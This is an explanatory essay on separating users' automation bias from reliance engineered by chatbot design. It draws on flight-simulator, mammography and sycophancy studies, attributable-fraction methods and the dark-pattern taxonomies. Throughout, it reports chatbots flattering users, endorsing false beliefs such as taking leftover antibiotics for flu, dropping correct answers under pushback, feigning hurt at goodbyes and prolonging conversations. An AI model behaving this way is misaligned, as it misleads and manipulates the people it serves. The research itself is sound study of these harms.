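# Distinguishing Engineered Reliance from Automation Bias in Assessments of Conversational AI

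## What automation bias and engineered reliance are

People who use chatbots sometimes accept wrong answers, and some come to depend on a chatbot in ways that do them no good. Psychologists who study how people work with machines attribute this to automation bias, the user's own tendency to favour automated output and discount contrary information. Researchers who study product design focus on how the company built the chatbot, since making it sound sure of itself, agree with the user or act like a friend may lead people to rely on it more than they should. Engineered reliance is the over-reliance that results from such design choices. A single conversation often contains both, so an evaluator who wants to know why people over-rely on a given chatbot has to tell them apart.

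Suppose a man with flu tells a warm, chatty chatbot that he feels low and thinks the antibiotics left over from last winter will clear it up. The chatbot replies that it is sorry he is having such a hard time, and that the antibiotics sound like a sensible idea. He takes them, but they do nothing against flu because it is caused by a virus.

The man brought the mistaken belief, the low mood and perhaps a habit of taking a computer's answer as settled. He could have checked the answer but did not. The product may have added the agreement. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) compared five language models with versions trained to give warmer replies. When a question included a user's false belief, the warm versions made about 11 percentage points more errors than the originals. Sadness in the user's message also widened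 the gap. No users took part in these tests, so the results show that warmth changed the answers, but not how many people would have accepted them. A plainer version of the same chatbot might have corrected the man, or it might have made the same mistake and he might have taken the same pills.

### Reliance, and when it is too much

Reliance means acting on a system's output or handing a decision to the system. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that trust guides the intention to rely, but that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Someone in a hurry can therefore act on an answer they doubt.

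Over-reliance is reliance that the system's quality does not warrant, typically accepting an output that is wrong. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, ignoring an output that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis from Microsoft, set the possibilities out in a grid:

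| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

An experimenter can fill in the grid by measuring how often users agree with correct outputs and how often they disagree with wrong ones. Both measures are necessary because an overall acceptance rate can't distinguish a user who accepts everything from a careful user of a very accurate system. The user who accepts everything scores 100% on the first measure and zero on the second.

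The grid classifies each decision by its outcome. In an example Passi and colleagues borrow from the researchers Fok and Weld, a person who is right 60% of the time consults an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and happens to meet the one case where it fails. Accepting the answer was sensible given what the person could have expected, but the grid counts it as over-reliance because the answer was wrong. A single accepted error is therefore weak evidence of over-reliance. An evaluator also needs to know how accurate the system usually is on that kind of question, and how accurate the user would have been alone.

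### From the cockpit to the chat window

Early research on automation bias focused on cockpits and control rooms, where computers had taken over jobs such as navigation and fault detection. In their 1997 review, *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley divided the ways people deal with such systems into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance and disuse is under-reliance. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without thinking enough about how people will perform around it. Parasuraman and Riley added that abuse by designers can promote misuse by operators, so the idea that a product can cause over-reliance is nearly as old as the field.

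Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied two kinds of automation bias errors. People commit an error of commission when they follow a machine's wrong prompt without checking it or despite contradictory information. They commit an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine failed to report it.

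In the classic experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, 80 students flew a simple flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the set-up. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

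Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (about 41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65%), although the correct reading was on the same screen. The aid still helped overall: students who had it handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with about 84 for those who didn't. On average, students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so exaggerated faith in its accuracy cannot fully explain their errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors.

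Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), which draws on an interview with Skitka, describes several habits that may explain these numbers. People prefer whatever takes the least mental effort. They work less hard when they share a task, even with a computer, and feel less responsible for the result. Many also treat the computer as an authority. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency, a closely related failure of monitoring, occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

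Other causes are less certain. A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues named inexperience, overconfidence, mental load, trust in the system and interface design as possible influences. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in computer-assisted pathology, reports that the literature has not settled whether these contribute consistently, or in which settings. Even the evidence on time pressure is mixed, with some experiments finding that time limits increase dependence on automation and others finding that they reduce it.

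Interface design is the item on Goddard's list that belongs to the product, and it can have a large effect. Aviation Today reports a study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed faults automatically. If the two groups were alike, a tendency shared by all the pilots cannot explain the difference. The older research on automation bias therefore already included effects of design, even though the term suggests a flaw in the user.

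More recent studies have found the same pattern with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

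The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. The review cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Users bring that attitude with them, but designers often decide how much effort a correction takes.

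### What conversation changes

Skitka's aid gave short prompts next to gauges that were always right, whereas a chatbot produces pages of fluent text, usually with nothing reliable beside it to check against. Passi and colleagues note that checking so much material is tiring, and that users often treat the fluency, length and speed of an answer as signs that it is accurate. A confident tone and a list of citations have a similar effect, and a language model can state an invented fact as confidently as a true one. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues give the example of lawyers, working in their own field, who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist.

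It is plausible that fluent text makes automation bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed automation bias when they used a language model for diagnosis. The trial is good evidence that the bias also occurs with language models. To show that fluency makes it worse, an experimenter would have to give the same wrong advice in fluent and in plain form.

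Chatbots also give social cues, such as asking follow-up questions and expressing sympathy. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues say these cues influence how competent and trustworthy people think chatbots are. Many chatbot answers are also only partly correct. A reply with four sound paragraphs and one dangerous sentence does not fit clearly into the grid above, because a user who accepts all of it has relied appropriately on the sound paragraphs and over-relied on the dangerous sentence.

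The largest change is that a chatbot can agree with its user. In the simulator, a student's opinions didn't influence what the aid announced, but a chatbot's answer depends on what the user has just written, including any mistakes. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for excessive agreement, flattery or validation. In one study of earlier models, cited by Passi and colleagues, more than 90% of answers to philosophical questions matched the views users had given when they introduced themselves. Language models have also apologised for correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones when a user asked whether they were sure, so the most natural way to check an answer is not safe. However, Passi and colleagues also cite evidence that several rounds of questions help people judge answers better. Sycophancy makes attribution difficult because the user can help produce the wrong answer he then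 accepts, as the man with flu did.

### Factual over-reliance and emotional dependence

Writers on chatbots also use "reliance" to mean emotional attachment. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), uses the word this way and discusses the design features and profit motives behind people's attachment to chatbots. Someone can be deeply attached to a chatbot that never gets a fact wrong, or believe a chatbot's false statement about antibiotics without feeling anything for it.

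The two also need different standards. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, observe that the threshold for over-reliance on a system's answers is fairly clear, because the user accepted a wrong output. Emotional support has no comparable marker, such as a set number of hours that is too many. They therefore count emotional reliance as excessive when it becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces the user's autonomy. As a working term, emotional dependence means attachment to a chatbot that persists or grows without matching benefit to the user. The definition refers to benefit because attachment alone may be harmless or even beneficial.

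Estimates of how common emotional reliance is vary widely with the measure. Nguyen and colleagues examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one behaviour linked to emotional over-reliance in 63.2% of the conversations, and visible signs of harm in 10.5%. OpenAI figures quoted in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users. The 63.2% figure comes from volunteers on apps built for companionship, and a single instance was enough for a conversation to count. The OpenAI figure covers everyone who uses a general-purpose assistant, most of whom want help with something else. The two figures are therefore not interchangeable, and they don't show how reliance differs between designs.

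The two problems also differ in timescale. An experimenter can measure factual over-reliance in an afternoon by planting wrong answers and seeing who accepts them. Dependence develops over weeks or months, and researchers have to look for it in questionnaires, usage logs and long transcripts.

### What "engineered reliance" adds

Engineered reliance is the over-reliance or dependence that a design choice adds, compared with a feasible alternative design. If 30 of every 100 users accept a wrong answer from a warm chatbot, and 20 of every 100 similar users accept one from a plainer version, the engineered part is 10 users in every 100. Automation bias may not explain all of the other 20, because the two versions may share other features that encourage people to rely on them.

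Engineered reliance does not have to be intended. If a company tunes a chatbot for warmth because users enjoy it, the effect on users is the same as if the company had meant to make them credulous. If people rely on a chatbot more because it has become more accurate, that reliance is warranted and does not count as engineered.

The phrase "engineered reliance" does not seem to have an established use in research. The closest earlier concept is the "abuse" of automation that Parasuraman and Riley described. The phrase also overlaps with dark patterns, which are deceptive or manipulative design choices, and popular accounts often say that a product is addictive "by design". The University of British Columbia's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* uses that wording in its headline, but the researcher it quotes names personal factors such as loneliness alongside the design elements. Most people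 who study the subject would probably accept that both play a part, but it is harder to say how much each contributes.

Apart from the question of who is responsible, the choice of label matters because it suggests a remedy. "Automation bias" suggests training the user, while "engineered reliance" suggests changing the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists proposals of the first kind, including AI literacy lessons and drills that test whether employees notice a system's mistakes.

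Training users and changing the product have both had mixed results. In a second experiment for NASA, Skitka taught some students about automation bias before they flew the simulator. They followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students given ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Changing the product by adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen prompt had no effect on either error. Another product change did better. Passi and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw background information next to an AI's output agreed with wrong outputs 47% of the time, compared with 61% for people who did not. They also warn that explanations can increase over-reliance.

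A wrong diagnosis can therefore lead to the wrong fix. A company that wrongly blames its users may spend money teaching them to double-check a chatbot it has tuned to agree with them. If it wrongly blames the design, it may remove a friendly manner that people valued and find that they accept the plainer version's mistakes just as readily.

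## How to divide over-reliance between design and user

To find out whether a chatbot's design led someone like the man with flu to accept a wrong answer, an evaluator has to compare what happened with what would have happened under another design.

### The design effect

Let Y stand for the outcome, with a value of 1 if a user accepts a wrong answer and 0 if not. Every user has one value of Y under the design that the evaluator is studying and another under a comparison design, an alternative version of the chatbot. For any one user, the effect of the design is the difference:

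> Y(studied design) − Y(comparison design)

If the result is 1, the user accepts the wrong answer under the studied design but would have rejected it under the other. If it is 0, the user would respond the same way under both designs. If it is −1, the studied design kept the user from accepting the wrong answer.

Nobody can observe both values, because the man with flu cannot ask about his antibiotics for the first time twice. Researchers get around this by assigning similar users to the two designs at random and comparing the groups:

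> Design effect = average Y under the studied design − average Y under the comparison design

Epidemiologists face the same problem when a disease has several causes. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* defines a potential outcome for each person under every combination of risk factors, as if someone could set each factor to a chosen value. An evaluator can treat a chatbot's flattery as one factor and the user's trust in AI as another.

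Because the design effect is an average, a design that misleads ten users and protects ten others has an effect of zero. The average can also understate how many people a design influenced, because it leaves out those who would have made the same mistake without it. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* discusses a related distinction, drawn by the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins, between excess and etiologic cases of a disease. Excess cases would not have occurred without the exposure, while etiologic cases are those the exposure helped to cause, even if something else would have caused them anyway. If flattery persuades a user whom a plain chatbot's confident tone would also have persuaded, that user is an etiologic case but not an excess one.

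### Why the shares do not add up

In this invented example, half of a chatbot's users have low trust in AI and half have high trust. The table shows how often each group accepts wrong answers from a plain chatbot and from a flattering one.

| | Plain chatbot | Flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Low-trust users** | 20% | 30% |
| **High-trust users** | 40% | 70% |
| **All users** | 30% | 50% |

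The company sells the flattering version, so its users accept 50% of wrong answers. This would fall to 30% if the company removed the flattery, or if it kept the flattery but every user had low trust. Both changes together would reduce it to 20%.

Epidemiologists would describe these results as attributable fractions. The formula in *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* takes the risk in the population, subtracts the risk that would remain with the cause at some baseline level, and divides by the original risk. The fraction is (50 − 30) / 50, or 40%, for flattery and also 40% for high trust. Removing both prevents (50 − 20) / 50, or 60%, of the over-reliance, which is less than the 80% obtained by adding the two fractions.

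The missing 20% comes from an interaction, which occurs when a design choice affects users with some trait more than others. Flattery adds 10 points among low-trust users and 30 points among high-trust users. The additional 20 points apply to half the users, so they amount to 10 points overall, or 20% of the 50-point total. Removing either flattery or high trust would eliminate that part of the over-reliance, so adding the two fractions counts it twice.

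*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* warns that fractions of this kind can even add up to more than 100%. Its remedy is to sort cases by "causal pies", the combinations of causes that are enough to produce the disease. Applied to the invented example, the idea gives the following breakdown:

| What the mistake required | Users per 100 | Share of over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
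| Neither flattery nor high trust | 20 | 40% |
| Flattery only | 10 | 20% |
| High trust only | 10 | 20% |
| Flattery and high trust together | 10 | 20% |

These shares add up to 100%, but someone still has to decide who is responsible for the last row. Removing flattery and high trust one at a time doesn't settle this either, because whichever is removed first accounts for 20 points and the other for 10. An evaluator could average the two results and assign 15 points to each cause, but no experiment could show that this division was correct.

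There is therefore not always a single correct way to calculate the user's share of the fault, but we can still calculate that a different design would have prevented 20 mistakes for every 100 users. Courts make a similar comparison when they consider whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct.

Assigning the user all the over-reliance that the design does not explain would also be a mistake. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a similar error in breast cancer research, where people have taken an attributable fraction of about 25% for the major risk factors to imply that the other 75% has no known cause. In the invented example, 30 of every 100 users still accept wrong answers without the flattery, and high trust accounts for only 10 of those 30.

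The estimate for the design is usually more reliable than the estimate for the user, because researchers can randomly assign people to a flattering chatbot but cannot easily assign them a lifelong trust in computers. Estimating the effect of removing high trust requires assuming that trusting users, if they became less trusting, would behave exactly like the low-trust group. They might not, because the groups could also differ in age, expertise or how much they care about the answer.

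The effect of a chatbot's design can also depend on the user in studies with real people. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students fix faulty machine-learning models with the help of two chatbots, a sycophantic one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. Before and after using each chatbot, the students rated their confidence in 12 statements about the task. Scores ranged from −100 for full confidence in wrong beliefs to 100 for full confidence in correct ones. Among students who used chatbots less often, final scores were about 22 points lower with the sycophantic chatbot than with the corrective one. Among frequent users, the gap estimated from the researchers' model was only about 4 points. Experience seems to have protected the students, although the estimate is rough because there were so few of them.

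The size of a design effect therefore depends on who uses the product. In the invented example, flattery adds 20 points when half the users have high trust, but would add 28 points if 90% did. A company that tests a chatbot on its own engineers may find a much smaller effect than it would find among the public.

### Choosing the comparison design

The result also depends on what the evaluator compares the chatbot with. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications each. Participants first decided alone, then saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and could change their minds. One group saw only the recommendation. The other groups could also explore explanations of it through a dashboard, one of two versions of a scripted chatbot, or a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. The researchers then looked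 at cases where the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong.

| Interface | Average share of correct first answers that participants kept |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 57% |
| Dashboard | 29% |
| Scripted chatbot, basic version | 23% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 11% |

The GPT-4 chatbot looks very harmful when compared with the bare recommendation, where the gap is 46 points. The gap is 18 points when compared with the dashboard and 12 points when compared with the basic scripted chatbot, though the 12-point gap was not statistically significant. Each figure measures the chatbot's effect relative to a different alternative, so none is its single "real" effect. The figures are also imprecise, because an AI that is right 70% of the time gives each participant only about three wrong recommendations. The researchers added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up to their preregistered study.

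Even the direction of a design's effect on reliance can be hard to predict. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard for industrial tasks and left open which one people would rely on more. The chatbot takes less effort to use but can hide the evidence behind an answer, while the dashboard lets users see how the data leads to a decision.

For engineered reliance, the most useful comparison is usually a plain chatbot with the same knowledge but without the feature in question. Bo and colleagues came close to this. Both of their chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same information, but only the sycophantic one was instructed to agree. The two did about equally well on a general computer-science test, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain the results. However, a separate model with access to the solutions identified the student's mistaken beliefs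 for both chatbots. An ordinary chatbot lacks this help, so removing sycophancy from a commercial product might do less good than the experiment suggests.

Comparing chatbots with search engines is a natural way to assess whether people should look things up with a chatbot at all. Bo and colleagues cite research in which people who searched with language models were more likely to ask questions that confirmed their views and to over-rely on incorrect results. But search engines and chatbots differ in many ways at once, including tone, sources and the number of answers, so the comparison does not show which feature is responsible.

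Comparing a chatbot with static text can help isolate the effect of conversation. If people accept a wrong claim more often from a chatbot than from a page with the same wording, the conversation itself probably made them more likely to accept it. This method works less well for flattery, because the wording of a fixed page does not change to match each reader's beliefs.

Comparing a chatbot with a human adviser shows whether people would be better off asking a person. But human advisers have faults too. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of financial advisers who steer clients towards the products that earn the adviser the biggest bonus. The comparison also reveals little about engineered reliance, because a company can't release a human adviser as a version of its chatbot.

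The design effect is the difference in over-reliance between two designs that the evaluator can describe, so neither design has to be neutral. Some people object to the whole exercise because no design is neutral, and they are right that even a "plain" chatbot has a tone. A curt, impersonal manner might make it seem more authoritative. An evaluator therefore can't claim that "flattery causes 40% of over-reliance" without saying what would replace the flattery.

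The comparison also depends on a judgement about which alternative the company should have offered, and this can't be settled with statistics. A company could make its product look harmless by comparing it with an even more flattering rival, and a critic could choose a chatbot so cautious that nobody would use it. Requiring the alternative to be feasible rules out a chatbot that never makes mistakes, but people could still disagree about many other choices.

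### Separating misplaced reliance from inability

The examples so far have mostly counted accepted wrong answers. That count mixes together people whose minds the AI changed and people who already believed the same wrong thing. Schemmer and colleagues separate them by asking for an answer before the advice as well as after it, a method that comes from research on human advisers. They then calculate two scores:

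> Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the user switches to the AI's correct answer ÷ all cases where the user was first wrong and the AI was right

> Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the user keeps a correct answer ÷ all cases where the user was first right and the AI was wrong

A perfect user would score 1 on both. A low RSR points to over-reliance and a low RAIR to under-reliance.

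In another invented example, someone answers 20 questions before and after seeing a chatbot's answers, eight of which are wrong. On those eight questions, the user is right at first on five and makes the same mistake as the chatbot on the other three. After seeing the chatbot's answers, the user keeps only two of the five right answers, so RSR is 2/5, or 0.4. On the 12 questions the chatbot gets right, the user is wrong at first on five and switches to the chatbot's answer on four of them, so RAIR is 4/5, or 0.8.

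This user ends up with the chatbot's wrong answer on six of the eight questions. On three of the six, the chatbot changed a right answer to a wrong one. On the other three, the user could not have spotted the error without knowing more about the subject.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) uses the same two-step procedure to measure how much damage wrong advice does. On the questions where the AI is wrong, Liu subtracts the user's accuracy before the advice from their accuracy after it. In the invented example, accuracy falls from five out of eight to two out of eight, a loss of about 38 percentage points. Liu tested this approach and a related one on data from five earlier studies with 1,074 participants. In a study of judgements about art, the people who best withstood misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct, so resistance to bad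 advice can simply reflect distrust of advice in general.

Over-reliance isn't always the main problem. When Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to spot fake hotel reviews, those who saw only the AI's verdict were fairly good at ignoring bad advice (an RSR of 72%) but poor at accepting good advice (an RAIR of 30%). Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised RAIR to 39% but hardly changed RSR.

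Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a further distinction. A person may follow an AI too often overall, or may follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. The researchers define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. They then compare four scores:

- R₀ is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always following the human.
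- R is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and makes the best possible choice between them in each case.
- Rₘ is the ideal decision-maker's score when they have to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does.
- B is the real person's score.

From these they calculate two losses, each as a share of the most that combining human and AI could gain:

> Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

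> Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

If R₀ is 70%, R is 85%, Rₘ is 84% and B is 75%, the reliance loss is 1/15, or about 7%, and the discrimination loss is 9/15, or 60%. This person would therefore benefit a lot from help recognising the AI's mistakes, but hardly at all from being told to trust it less.

Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal's team had suggested that explanations failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on the AI. The participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little, and most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

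By this definition, a user who follows a 99.999% accurate system on the rare occasion it is wrong has not over-relied, because the ideal decision-maker would usually have followed it too.

### Applying the measures to chatbots

Researchers have begun to use these scores with chatbots. The figures from He and colleagues in the table above are RSR scores, which show a difference between the dashboard and GPT-4 chatbot groups that the switching rate alone would have missed. When participants first disagreed with the AI, both groups switched to its answer 57% of the time. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses RAIR and RSR to study AI advice with systematic errors, which may interact with the user's own tendency to ignore how common something is.

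Flattery causes a more serious difficulty, because these measures work best when the AI's answer does not depend on the user's. Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which the AI confirms the user's first answer, because such cases don't show whether the user relied on the AI. Guo and colleagues define the reliance level only for disagreements. An evaluator therefore couldn't calculate RAIR, RSR or a reliance level for a chatbot that always agreed with the user, yet this could be the most harmful design for people with mistaken beliefs. The man with flu would not be counted in any of these scores, because he and the chatbot agreed from the start.

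The design effect avoids this problem because it compares users' final results. Bo and colleagues also included agreement in their measure of reliance. They divided each student's work into stretches and classified a stretch as over-reliance when the student asked a question based on a misconception, the chatbot confirmed it, and the student acted on the reply. Students brought misconceptions to both chatbots at similar rates and relied on both to a similar degree overall, but they spent significantly more of their time over-relying on the sycophantic one. They achieved about 5% of the possible improvement in their models with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 49% with the corrective one.

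Long conversations are harder to score because, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues point out, an early suggestion can shape a decision many turns later. They recommend tracking how much of the chatbot's text remains in the user's final work and whether the user achieved their goal. Either measure can serve as the outcome Y, as long as the evaluator collects it under both designs.

Measures of dependence do not by themselves show whether the design or the user is responsible. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes a dependency ratio, which divides the AI's performance alone by the performance of the human and AI together, and a drift rate, which tracks how a person's unaided performance changes over time. The paper tests both only in simulation. A high dependency ratio may just mean that the AI is very good. A decline in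 unaided skill is more worrying, but it suggests the design is responsible only if users of a comparable product decline less.

### What each explanation predicts

Automation bias and engineered reliance lead to different expectations about what happens when an evaluator changes one thing and holds the rest constant.

| Test | If automation bias is the cause | If engineered reliance is the cause |
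|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature, such as flattery | Users accept about as many wrong answers as before | Users accept fewer wrong answers |
| Show identical text with the label "AI" or "human" | Users accept more wrong answers under the "AI" label | Acceptance depends on the wording and changes little with the label |
| Follow the same people across several chatbots | They over-rely on all of them | They over-rely mainly on those with the feature |
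| Compare trusting and sceptical users | Trusting users over-rely more on every design | The feature increases over-reliance even among sceptical users |

The prediction about labels follows from one cause of automation bias listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that people may regard an automated system as superior to their own judgement. If they do, the word "AI" should make them trust a text somewhat more, whatever it says. The test is harder to interpret when a company advertises its chatbot as an expert, because the company has then helped to create the label's authority.

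Over-reliance that persists across designs is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. Most chatbots write fluently and confidently, so users who over-rely on all of them may be responding to features the products share. A change in over-reliance after a feature is removed is better evidence of engineered reliance, provided the chatbot's accuracy on other questions stays the same.

When the two causes interact, both columns of the table will partly apply. In the invented example with flattery, trusting users over-rely more than sceptical ones even on the plain chatbot, as expected from automation bias. Flattery raises over-reliance in both groups, as expected from engineered reliance, but more among trusting users. An evaluator who reports only the average would miss that trusting users are at greatest risk.

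Users' own explanations don't help much. In the study by Bo and colleagues, 17 of the 24 students did not notice the sycophancy. Many of those who saw some difference between the chatbots attributed it to how they had phrased their questions, so people in this position would blame themselves for an effect of the design.

Watching how people behave with a single chatbot has a similar limitation. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people using a chatbot that gave planted misinformation. Those who over-relied most tended to skip the instructions and paste in whole sections of its replies. But everyone used the same chatbot, and the researchers set time limits so that participants would need its help. The pasting could reflect a careless habit, an interface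 that made copying easy, or the deadline. Researchers have to vary these separately to distinguish their effects, as experiments with sycophantic and warm chatbots do for design features.

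## Dark-pattern taxonomies for chatbots

For an evaluator who plans to change a chatbot's features one at a time, lists of dark patterns are a good source of features to try first. Dark patterns are deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine a user's autonomy or well-being. Researchers first compiled lists of them for websites and have recently extended the lists to chatbots.

### Where the term comes from

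The designer Harry Brignull introduced the term "dark patterns" in 2010, on a website he set up to draw attention to the problem. He described them as tricks "that make you do things that you didn't mean to", such as buying something, and listed 12 types. *Theorizing Deception* (2024) notes that Brignull and many others now prefer "deceptive design", partly because people also use "dark" to describe skin tone.

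Not every pattern on these lists is deceptive. "Confirmshaming" makes people feel guilty for declining an offer, but they can usually see what is going on. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur et al., 2021) compared 19 definitions from research papers, regulators and legislation and found little agreement. Eight definitions mentioned the designer's intent, and ten left out any benefit to the company or harm to the user. The patterns resembled one another only loosely, though all of them changed either the choices open to users or the information users received.

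Mathur and colleagues gave four possible reasons to object to a design: it makes individual users worse off, it harms society (for example, by weakening competition), it undermines a regulation, or it interferes with people's ability to decide for themselves. These reasons can conflict. A user may enjoy a chatbot's flattery and come to no harm from it, yet still make a decision they would not have made without it.

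An evaluator needs a baseline to say that a design makes users worse off. Mathur and colleagues acknowledge that setting one is hard because preferences vary and all marketing tries to shape them. *Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) suggests using the standard version of a function as the baseline. A design is then a dark pattern if it fails to do something the standard version does, and the difference benefits the owner at the user's expense. This works well for a shopping cart because most people agree on what one should do. They don't agree on how a chatbot should talk, so the evaluator still has to choose and defend a baseline.

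By 2024 there were so many lists of dark patterns that Gray, Santos, Bielova and Mildner combined them in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*. They assessed more than 200 patterns and identified 64 types on three levels, according to *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD Recognise and Avoid Dark Patterns on Social Media* (2025). The upper two levels describe strategies that could appear in any technology, and the lowest describes the form they take in a particular setting. The general strategies should carry over to chatbots, but someone has to work out what they look like in a conversation.

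### The 37 chatbot patterns

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) is the most detailed attempt at a taxonomy, with 37 patterns in five areas of concern. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital rights nonprofit, published it in May 2026. The researchers began with the existing literature, which CDT's summary says contained hundreds of patterns. They removed those that did not apply to chatbots, worked out how each of the others could appear, looked for examples in current products, and grouped the results.

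| Area of concern | Patterns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | 9 | A chatbot promises to keep a secret that company staff may be able to read |
| Informationally misleading design | 8 | An app markets its chatbot as a companion that cares |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | 4 | An app rewards people for logging in every day |
| False social and emotional connection | 7 | A chatbot acts hurt when the user says goodbye |
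| Incentivized and coercive monetization | 9 | An app sends a blurred "romantic selfie" that only paying users can open |

The total depends on how finely the authors divided the patterns. Their summary table has only 33 rows because four rows combine two patterns each.

The evidence that these patterns exist is also uneven. Some examples come from published research or news reports, and others from prompts the authors tried. The authors warn that a chatbot may respond differently another time, so their examples show how a pattern can appear but not how often it does. They had not yet seen real cases of two patterns: chatbot companies charging users to avoid losing something they already had, and companies targeting users at vulnerable moments. They describe the patterns' effects on users as hypothetical.

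### Patterns that could increase reliance

Several of the patterns involve overstating what a chatbot can do. The companion app Replika tells new users that it will help them manage stress by being "a companion that truly cares", and some chatbots have claimed that they never invent facts. Such claims could strengthen the habit of treating a computer as an authority, a suspected cause of automation bias.

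A chatbot can also mislead people without saying anything false. In selective framing, it emphasises some facts and leaves out others, such as the arguments against what the user wants to do. Sycophancy often has the same result, because a chatbot that mirrors the user's opinion is less likely to mention the other side. Joshi and colleagues discuss sycophancy under false social connection, but their executive summary lists it under misleading information. It belongs in both categories, since agreement can confirm a mistaken belief and make the chatbot more likeable.

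Other patterns prolong the conversation. ChatGPT and Claude often end a reply with a follow-up question or an offer to reveal something more, which Joshi and colleagues compare to infinite scrolling on social media. They also criticise a ChatGPT pop-up that suggests taking a break. Its "Keep chatting" button is large and black, while the option to stop is a line of small text that reads "This was helpful".

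Longer conversations give people more opportunities to rely on a chatbot, but a follow-up question can prevent a mistake. If the chatbot had asked the man with flu what a doctor had prescribed the antibiotics for, he might not have taken them. Joshi and colleagues accept that many of their patterns can be useful. But they classify ChatGPT's and Claude's requests for room dimensions as a privacy pattern, although the user had asked for advice about furniture and the measurements would probably have improved it.

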